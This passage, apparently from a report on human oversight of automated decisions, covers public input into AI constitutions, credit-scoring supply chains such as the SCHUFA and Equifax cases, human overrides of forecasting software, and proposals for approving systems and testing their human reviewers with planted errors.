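The models spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas, without making drives longer. Choosing organisations at random also brought the inequality figure down, to 32, so the shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values made a difference. But this was a simulation, so volunteers couldn't turn down trips and staff couldn't choose an organisation lower on the list. The researchers also didn't compare the 23 models with a simple formula that one manager could have written, so it is unclear whether all the voting was necessary.

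The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

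A food charity's software makes one kind of decision, whereas a language model has to respond to almost anything. Developers can train a language model with *Constitutional AI*, in which the model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, called its constitution. The developer normally writes this list, which might include a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

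In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI, asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about the chatbot's behavior and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

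The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which reduced 1,127 statements to 275. To choose among them, they used software that found two groups of participants whose members voted alike. It then gave each statement a score for *group-aware consensus*, the share of the first group who agreed multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers set that cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's.

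About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on knowledge and mathematics tests, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

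These differences fit the two lists, but the researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The experiment also does not show that public involvement itself reduced the bias, because Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by adding a principle about disability themselves.

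### How the counting rule changes the verdict

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus is meant to prevent this by giving a low score to any statement that even one group rejects.

Suppose 100 users of a social network are asked whether it should leave up jokes that mock disabled people, put a warning over them or remove them. The users fall into three groups, and the table gives the share of each group who would accept each option.

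| Group | Leave up | Warning | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 users who dislike moderation | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 40 users who prefer warnings | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| 15 disabled users | 5% | 30% | 95% |

Each person in a hypothetical group ranks the options from most to least acceptable. The next table shows four ways to combine these rankings.

| Method | Leave up | Warning | Remove | Winner |
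| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count first choices | 45 | 40 | 15 | Leave up |
| Borda points | 90 | 140 | 70 | Warning |
| Group-aware consensus, three groups | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 | Remove |
| Group-aware consensus, last two groups merged | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.38 | Warning |

Each option wins under at least one method, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. In a direct vote between a warning and removal, the warning wins 85 to 15, and the 15 who prefer removal are the people the jokes are about.

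Group-aware consensus protects the disabled users only if the software puts them in a separate group. It groups people by how they vote, and these 15 might seem only slightly stricter than the 40 who prefer warnings. If the software merges them with the 40, their objection to the warning has little effect. The American exercise had only two groups, so the software could easily have merged a small minority with distinctive needs into one of them.

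Giving every group an equal say could also let the 15 users block a rule that the other 85 wanted, if the 15 were instead people who enjoyed the jokes and rejected any restriction. Someone has to decide which minorities deserve extra protection, and why. Another vote can't settle this, because it would also need a counting rule.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Many automated moderation systems already rely on a hidden majority vote. Developers pay several people to label each comment as toxic or not, keep the most common answer, and train a classifier to predict it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers explicitly choose whose votes count.

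Their system learns to predict how each person who labelled the original data would judge a new comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for instance 12 people, half of them women, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American jurors. The software picks matching people from the original labellers, predicts their judgements, and repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to reach an overall verdict. It can also show how the jurors' predicted judgements split.

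The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. They changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

The 14% measures how often the choice of jury changed the decision, not how often it made the decision better. The researchers argue that people disagree about what counts as toxic, so no outside standard could settle which decisions were better. The jurors' judgments are also only predictions. If very few non-binary people labelled the original data, the predictions for several non-binary jurors may all be guesses based on the same few individuals.

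Whoever designs the jury has a lot of power. In the example above, a moderator could get the jokes removed by giving disabled users seven of the 12 seats, or keep them up by giving those seats to the users who dislike moderation. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A moderator could use this to spot fragile decisions or, dishonestly, to get the result they wanted. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits depend on a well-intentioned user. Publishing each jury's make-up and the reasons for it would at least let outsiders object.

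Kyriakou and Otterbacher's *Modular oversight methodology*, published by Cambridge University Press, has people make judgements, whereas Jury Learning predicts them. They propose it for software developers who can't see inside a system they want to use. It has five phases: preparation, recruitment, inspection, review and decision.

Suppose a developer wants to add another company's image-describing service to a hiring tool. The developer recruits a varied crowd of paid online workers to review the service's descriptions of photos of different people. If the workers find that it describes darker-skinned people in stereotyped ways, the developer can build a correction or choose another service. The developer can repeat the exercise after launch in case the system's behaviour changes.

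Workers might notice an insulting description that would pass an accuracy test. But Kyriakou and Otterbacher offer the method as a first step, and they concede that truly putting society in the loop is unrealistic. The developer selects and pays the crowd that stands in for society, and decides what to do about the findings. The developer may also have a deadline and a contract with the supplier.

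### What AI developers have changed

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people on details but did not let them make the key design decisions.

As a result of its experiment, Anthropic added one principle to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights, according to its model card for the Claude 3 models (2024). In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The main author was Amanda Askell, the company's in-house philosopher, according to VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said at an event that Anthropic had been open that this is not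 a constitution "flowing from the governed", as Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports. At the same event, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic acknowledged that Claude does not follow the document 100% of the time. Even a constitution written by the public would therefore not guarantee the behaviour the public wanted.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rulebook, and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the AI had already learned from data on human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy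 theories.

Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. Considering such risks is a sensible reason to reject a popular proposal, but it means the company had the final say. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

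The Collective Intelligence Project now surveys people in more than 70 countries every two months. Agnew, its research director, says it tests AI models against their answers. This lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with public opinion without waiting for its developer to hold a consultation. But the developer doesn't have to act on a poor score, and the project's own *Democracy and AI* (2025) says that "usable leverage remains limited".

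People also have limited time to answer surveys. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that debate AI policy on people's behalf. The agents shifted policies towards the preferences of the people they represented. But agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence, so people who knew how to instruct an agent could gain an advantage that a ballot wouldn't give them. The 746 participants in a study preferred these agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

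## Oversight when many companies share a system or a supply chain

Most of the oversight described so far is designed for a system that one organisation runs and can change. But a bank may buy its credit scores from another company, which collects its data from many more. An employee at the bank who suspects an error can't inspect the system that made it.

Companies also affect each other through what they order. A shop's software orders stock from a warehouse, whose software orders from a manufacturer. Each company makes its own decision but treats the order it receives as evidence of what customers want, whereas in the credit chain several companies contribute to one decision about one person.

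### A credit refusal from start to finish

Suppose a phone company wrongly records that a customer missed three payments. It sends the record to a scoring company, which gives the customer a low score, and a bank then refuses the customer a loan.

| | Can see | Can change | Answers for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone company | Its own billing records | The payment record | The accuracy of that record |
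| Scoring company | Records from many firms, and its own formula | The score | The score, and sometimes the refusal |
| Bank | The application and the score | The loan decision | The refusal |
| Customer | The refusal, and whatever the companies disclose | Nothing directly | – |

A bank employee with plenty of time and full authority might still uphold this refusal, because the file lists three missed payments. Complaining to the scoring company may not help either. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in a January 2025 order that Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, routinely settled disputes by following the instructions of the firm that had supplied the data, even when it had evidence that the firm was unreliable.

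### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide who answers for such a refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the German scoring company SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

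If that were right, nobody could give OQ the explanation that EU data protection law requires for people who face automated decisions. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, because it had made no decision. The lender might owe her one but generally wouldn't have the information. The court closed this gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

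The law therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. The judges let the German court decide whether German law provides one. That court had serious doubts, partly because the German statute regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them.

The judgment puts the duty to explain on the company that holds the formula. Its weakness is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it. If one bank refuses everyone below a cutoff and another treats the score as one factor among twenty, the same score is a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. The law firm TLT expects scoring companies to ask lenders for assurances that they don't draw strongly on scores. Such a promise is easy to make, so a regulator would need to check how often each lender approves people with low scores.

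It is also unclear where a useful human review would take place. Someone in OQ's position might need one at both the scoring company and the bank. The scoring company's reviewer can correct the payment record but may know nothing about the loan, and the bank's reviewer can consider the applicant's new job but can't recalculate the score.

### Providers, deployers and the firms behind them

The AI Act gives design duties to the provider and duties of use to the deployer. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, an article for a training company, Hennis (2026) points out that a firm takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system. Data protection duties, by contrast, stay with whichever organisation decides about the person. Hennis argues that this organisation can contract out testing and logging to a supplier, but not the required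 human involvement. After the SCHUFA ruling, though, the supplier may be one of the companies that decides.

Many supply chains involve more than two organizations. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of exam-monitoring software sold to universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly on some faces, the monitoring software will too. The university can see which students the software flags but not how Amazon trained the model. Amazon can inspect the model but may not know how a particular university uses it.

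A firm can often see only one or two steps along its supply chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call its *accountability horizon*. Assessing a system's risks properly requires knowing both how it was built and how it is used, and in many chains no single firm knows both. Inspecting each firm separately might not help, because a fault can also arise from the way two sound components interact. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes this problem and favours dividing responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A regulator would first have to find out who supplies whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on this as relatively underdeveloped.

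Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft AI Act because it could make a small firm responsible for how a general AI service had been trained if the firm put it to a new, high-risk use. The firm couldn't inspect or change that training, and the developer would have no obligations. The final Act partly fixes this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

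### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code behind some of its credit scores. The new code used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate facts that depend on dates, such as late card payments. According to the CFPB, more than 600,000 people received scores at least ten points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

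Equifax began investigating on 22 March and fixed the fault on 8 April, according to Newsday's description of the company's settlement with New York. In an August 2022 letter published by the U.S. Senate, three members of Congress cited press reports that Equifax had begun alerting lenders only in May, and that lenders were still trying to learn which applicants were affected.

One big bank reported that 18% of its applicants had received wrong scores, by eight points on average. Even if every error was downward, the average score across all its applicants would have fallen by only about 1.4 points, and a small change in the mix of applicants could hide a drop of that size. An employee who read a single file would have seen a plausible score and no sign of a problem.

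Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* advised people who had applied for credit in those weeks to contact their lender. The lender could reconsider the loan but needed the correct score from Equifax. Equifax also offered to reimburse lenders for correcting interest rates. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement that may cover about four million people. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the final hearing is due in January 2027, nearly five years after the error.

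### Why 200 lenders can miss the same fault

Suppose 200 lenders buy scores from one company. In a normal month, each lender refuses about four people whose records otherwise look good. Then a fault lowers the scores of people who recently moved house, which adds two such refusals a month at each lender.

The number of odd refusals a lender sees each month varies by chance. If the refusals are independent of each other, a lender that wants false alarms in fewer than one month in 100 should investigate only when it sees ten or more. With the fault, a lender averages six a month and has about an 8% chance of reaching ten, so about 92% of lenders would not investigate that month.

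Across all 200 lenders, the number of odd refusals rises from about 800 to 1,200. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than 60, so anyone who saw the total would know that something had changed. The cause would also be fairly obvious, because if recent movers normally make up a tenth of odd refusals, their number would jump from 80 to 480. A single lender would see two or three recent movers among its six odd refusals and have little reason to think about addresses.

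More careful reviewers at each lender wouldn't solve this, because the evidence they need is in other companies' files. The scoring company has everyone's scores but usually doesn't know which refusals the lenders found odd.

### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, the kind of pooled data that a single employer never sees. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applicants by scoring how they played online games. Employers typically rejected applicants whom the software didn't recommend.

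Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. One reason may be that 12 of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to different employers. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the recommendations had been independent.

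The study also shows that pooling data can hide a fault. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But when the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Whoever pools the data therefore has to keep the details needed to compare results by position. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, so these figures are less certain than the overall rejection rates.

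Researchers disagree about how much harm a shared system causes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who found that the overall outcome can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm beats every alternative they have, because they all make the same mistakes. Yet Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of excluding someone everywhere. Separate tools might well reject many of the same people if they measured similar traits. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

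### Incident reports and shared logs

Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. This should help with dramatic failures, but people can report only what they notice, and nobody would see two extra refusals a month as a serious incident. To catch the fault in the example, lenders would have to report routine figures, such as how many refusals they reversed and what those applicants had in common.

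A *shared log* would record each decision in a common format, including the supplier, the software version, the result and any later correction. An analyst could use it to count odd cases across firms. Once someone had found a fault, a lender could also look up everyone scored by the faulty version. Equifax's lenders were apparently still waiting for that information four months later.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data move between companies, but warn that firms may not know what to record or whom they will have to answer to. A log of every loan refusal in a country would also be a serious privacy risk. Lenders could reduce that risk by sharing monthly counts for each group and software version instead of names. The counts would still reveal something about each lender's business to competitors, so a regulator or an independent body might have to hold the data. Pymetrics gave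 its data to Bommasani and colleagues under an agreement that barred the company from editing or vetoing their research, which suggests that commercial secrecy isn't always an obstacle.

### Which changes to sales forecasts helped

People in supply chains have been changing automated stock plans for decades, and researchers can often compare the original plan, the change and what customers bought.

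In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a retailer and makers of food, medicines and cleaning products. Software produced the forecasts, and staff then changed 75% of them. At the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points.

Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large change only when they have a good reason, since managers will notice if it goes wrong, but often make small changes to show that they are doing their job. Downward changes also helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, probably because staff were too optimistic about promotions. If staff had made only their downward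 changes, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points.

At the retailer, upward changes raised the error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would keep a shop from running out, which is deliberately more than expected sales. This is the omitted payoff problem again, because the researchers measured the changes against a goal the staff didn't have. The retailer couldn't tell whether the changes were useful either, because it had never decided how often running out was acceptable.

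*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found results no better than the earlier ones. Staff's changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products, and large downward changes again did best. The researchers found only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked. Correcting the changed forecasts for people's usual biases improved them, so a company can benefit from its staff's judgment without accepting every number they enter.

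### Merchants and warehouse packers

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested buyers' overrides of software recommendations at an American car parts retailer. The software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

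This design avoids the selective labels problem in bail research because the researchers could see what happened both with and without the overrides. The overrides made stores 5.77% less profitable overall, but raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for new parts, while buyers could ask the manufacturers, who supply car dealers during the warranty period and know which parts are starting to fail. The buyers did worse than the software on established and declining products, which made up most of the range. The retailer might therefore do best to let buyers override the software only for new parts.

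*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of another large retailer, similarly found that managers can improve forecasts when past data are scarce or conditions are uncertain. But their changes could do harm when others in the business pressured them or when they had the wrong incentives.

In warehouses, a worker may override the software by reaching for a different box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers at the Chinese company Alibaba departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sun and colleagues distinguish cases where the packer had information the software lacked, and so had a better solution, from cases where the instruction was too complicated.

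The researchers changed the software to anticipate when packers would switch to a larger box, rather than telling packers to obey it. In a randomised field experiment, this reduced switches from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut the average packing time for those packages by 4.5%. Here the overrides were most useful for showing what was wrong with the instructions.

### Management by exception

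In *management by exception*, software places orders within set limits by itself, and people see only the rest. This is a form of deferral based on how unusual an order is, not on the software's confidence. Fildes and Goodwin's retailer had four people for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If the limits flagged 2% of the forecasts, each person would examine about 130 a week, and nobody would waste time on small tweaks.

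Limits work well against absurd results. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions automatic pricing software that offered thousands of products for £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum price would have prevented this. The paper also mentions a textbook whose price reached $23 million because software set prices by tracking competitors. If one seller always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than that seller, each round of changes raises the price by about 24%. A $100 book would pass $1 million after 44 rounds, although neither rule looks absurd on its own.

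Staff also need a way to add information before the software orders, because a list of unusual orders doesn't show where people know more than the software. If a shop plans a half-price sale that nobody has entered into the system, the software will place a normal order, and no one will see it because it won't be on the list.

### How an error passes from shop to factory

Errors too small to trigger a review can grow as they move between firms. Suppose 200 shops each sell 100 units of a product a week and keep two weeks' stock. They all use the same forecasting software, which develops a fault and predicts sales of 108. Each shop's software orders 108 units for the coming week and 16 more to bring its stock up to two weeks of the new forecast. A person reviews only orders more than 25% above or below normal, so each order of 124 goes through without review.

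The warehouse also keeps two weeks' stock and treats the shops' orders as demand. It receives orders for 24,800 units instead of 20,000, so it orders 24,800 plus 9,600 for its own stock. A week later, the shops have unsold goods and go back to ordering 100 each. The warehouse now has too much stock and cuts its order sharply.

| Units | Normal week | First week of the fault | Second week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
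| Customers buy | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Shops order | 20,000 | 24,800 | 20,000 |
| Warehouse orders | 20,000 | 34,400 | 10,400 |

The manufacturer sees demand rise by 72% and then fall to about half its normal level, even though customers buy the same amount throughout. This growth in the swings is called the *bullwhip effect*, and a real change in sales can also start it.

A planner at the warehouse is the first person to see anything unusual, because the warehouse's order of 34,400 exceeds the limit. The planner checks and finds that all 200 shops have increased their orders. The shops have all made the same mistake, like voters fooled by the same misleading video, but their agreement looks like strong evidence that customers want more. The planner could discover the mistake by comparing the shops' orders with their sales at the till, but only if the shops share their sales figures.

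## Approving a system, and testing its overseers, before it is used

The lenders and the warehouse planner were looking for faults in software that their firms already relied on. By then, an organisation has paid for its system and may have laid off the staff who used to do the work, so it has little incentive to discover that the system or its overseers are failing. Green, who surveyed the 41 oversight policies described earlier, argues that governments should investigate both the system and its overseers before the system is used.

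### Green's argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many policies let a government use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. This condition protects the public only if that person can reliably spot bad decisions and improve them.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
4. Officials and the public feel safer anyway because a person is present, so they accept systems they should have rejected.
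5. When such a system does harm, the people who bought and built it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green concludes that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems and shift the blame for them onto junior staff.

The third premise has the most evidence behind it, though much depends on the word "reliably". The fourth rests mainly on how courts and agencies defend their tools. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted COMPAS scores in sentencing, it praised risk scores as accurate but also warned of their errors. It then upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough. Austria's employment service similarly promotes its algorithm as objective and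 precise, but answers critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

In these examples, officials defended the tools by pointing to human review. The examples don't show that the officials would have given up the tools without it, and that would be very hard to show.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the fifth premise its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

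Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. On television the following year, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, because they chose to use the system.

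The detective may still have deserved some of the blame. A match that is right one time in 25 could be a reasonable lead, as long as investigators look for other evidence before they arrest anyone. But then the department needed to know, before it used the system, whether its investigators would look for that evidence.

Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the operator could not see the malfunction. Operators are more likely to be blamed in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

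Aviation rules show how official tests can leave the human overseer to take the blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. But people are bad at taking over suddenly. If a crash results from the way the pilot and the software interacted, the autopilot has still met its standard, so under the rules, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

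### What an approval file would contain

Green proposes two stages. First, the agency writes a report that justifies the system and the planned oversight. Then it publishes the report, and may not use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. For the benefits agency in the earlier examples, the file would include:

- an argument that the use is acceptable at all, since Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became;
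- an account of how much discretion the decision needs, which is little for comparing an income with a limit but a lot for judging whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment;
- tests of the system's accuracy and fairness on this particular task, including whether its data measure the right thing;
- the source code, the training data and a record of how the developers built the system;
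- experiments showing that staff can oversee the system as planned, and that it improves their decisions;
- a plan for monitoring staff after launch, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

The second and third items determine the system's role. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green recommends relying mainly on the algorithm and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

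Green suggests running the experiments first with lay people, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then with the staff who would oversee the system.

The second stage could copy existing procedures. An ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, like the one in Oakland, requires city departments to get the elected council's approval, after a public discussion, before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how it addressed them in the final rule. This is a weaker check because the agency still makes the decision, although courts can review whether it responded to the comments.

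### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) made a narrower proposal while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The draft Act required *conformity assessments*, which check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Walter wanted these also to test whether people can judge the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. At its simplest, the test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those of the system alone. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter called for randomised controlled trials.

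A bad result can have two causes that need different remedies. If reviewers make a good system's decisions worse, Walter wants the law to limit or prohibit their intervention. If the system is biased and reviewers can't correct it, the organisation shouldn't use it in its current form. A test therefore has to measure the system both alone and with reviewers. Ideally, it should also measure staff working without the system, since that is often the real alternative.

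Walter also describes a 2022 experiment run with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased, but their decisions were no better on average. Feedback on past decisions helped people both notice the bias and decide better. Spotting bad advice and correcting it seem to be separate skills, so a test of overseers should measure how often they correct bad advice rather than how often they suspect it.

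The benefits agency could run such a test on 6,000 old claims whose right answers it knows. Suppose it expects the machine to be wrong in about 10% of the claims that reviewers will see. It plants 600 wrong decisions, 200 of each of three types. Twenty reviewers work through 300 files each at the planned pace, with their usual interruptions, and don't know how many errors there are. When they change a decision they give a reason, so the agency can also sort the false alarms by type. Suppose these are the results:

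| Planted error | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled for the same reason | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly salary read as monthly | 170 of 200 (85%) | 54 of 5,400 (1.0%) | +116 |
| Document missing from the file | 130 of 200 (65%) | 81 of 5,400 (1.5%) | +49 |
| Rule misapplied | 30 of 200 (15%) | 135 of 5,400 (2.5%) | −105 |
| Total | 330 of 600 (55%) | 270 of 5,400 (5.0%) | +60 |

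On balance, reviewers remove 60 wrong decisions. At the earlier figures of £500 of harm per wrong decision and £5 per review, the benefit and the cost are both £30,000. Reviewers do more harm than good when they try to correct how the machine applies the rule. If the agency told them not to do this and had specialists test the rule instead, the net reduction could rise to 165 wrong decisions.

The agency should set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, if it had already bought the system, it could look at the 55% total and decide that was good enough. The agency might require reviewers to correct at least half the errors of each type and to prevent more harm than they cost, a standard these reviewers would not meet.

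Such a test is much harder when errors are rare. If the machine were wrong in only 1% of claims, the 6,000 files would contain 20 errors of each type. A detection rate of about 50% would then have a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points, compared with seven for 200 errors. Planting extra errors would narrow the margin, but because of the low-prevalence effect, the result would be closer to an upper limit on the detection rate in real work. Reviewers who failed even this easier test would probably do no better at work.

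Planted errors also cover only the faults that someone has thought of, and people may try harder when they know they are being tested. Security screening partly addresses the second problem by testing screeners during ordinary work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes the method in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed each one. A benefits agency could do the same after launch, provided no planted decision reached a claimant.

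### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Green acknowledges several reasons to involve a person that error counts don't capture: government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, people tend to find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them, and they often can't inspect or challenge its decisions. A person can listen to a claimant, explain a refusal in terms the claimant can answer, and take responsibility for it. That may justify the expense even if the number of errors stays the same.

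These reasons support some kinds of review much better than others. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds doesn't give the patients a hearing or an explanation. An agency would respect its claimants more by offering a proper hearing to those who want one than by having a clerk glance at every file. It could test these hearings by checking whether claimants understood the reasons for the decision and whether reviewers changed it when a claimant brought new facts that justified a change.

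Another reply is that some reviewers do add accuracy. Walter cites the Allegheny screeners against Green, and about one bail judge in ten did better than the algorithm. Green asks agencies to prove that their form of oversight works and explicitly rejects abandoning human oversight altogether, although the brief lists Green among researchers who want to do so. The two therefore largely agree about testing but differ over what a good result would justify. Green thinks even perfect reviewers couldn't make police facial recognition acceptable, and might make it harder to oppose. An experiment can't settle that disagreement, which is why Green also wants public approval.

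### Whether approval bodies would do better

The people who approve systems can also fail. The West Midlands police committee depends on the police for its evidence, and a council with dozens of long technical files to read may just trust the summaries. The council's vote would then create the same false sense of security that Green attributes to individual reviewers. Green admits that public participation in these decisions remains an open challenge, and doesn't offer evidence that councils are good at telling sound systems from faulty ones. Delaying a new system also does harm if the existing process is worse.

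Approval bodies have a large advantage because their workload depends on the number of systems, not the number of decisions. A council can spend 40 hours examining a system that makes a million decisions a day, far longer than any reviewer could spend on a single file. But it has to repeat some of that work when the supplier changes the software.

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes to deal with fallible overseers through *institutionalised distrust*, an idea from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and divide power because they assume that officials may be mistaken or self-interested, and this gives citizens better grounds to trust them. The EDPS summarises Laux's six principles for overseers of AI:

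- organisations justify their use of a system in detailed reports;
- auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate;
- several people or bodies share in decisions;
- each overseer has a narrow mandate;
- people can challenge oversight in court;
- organisations disclose how their oversight works and how it performed in tests.

Rotating auditors, for example, gives them less reason to please a client in the hope of more work, but it also removes people who have just learned how the system works. Laux acknowledges that the principles wouldn't make AI systems risk-free.

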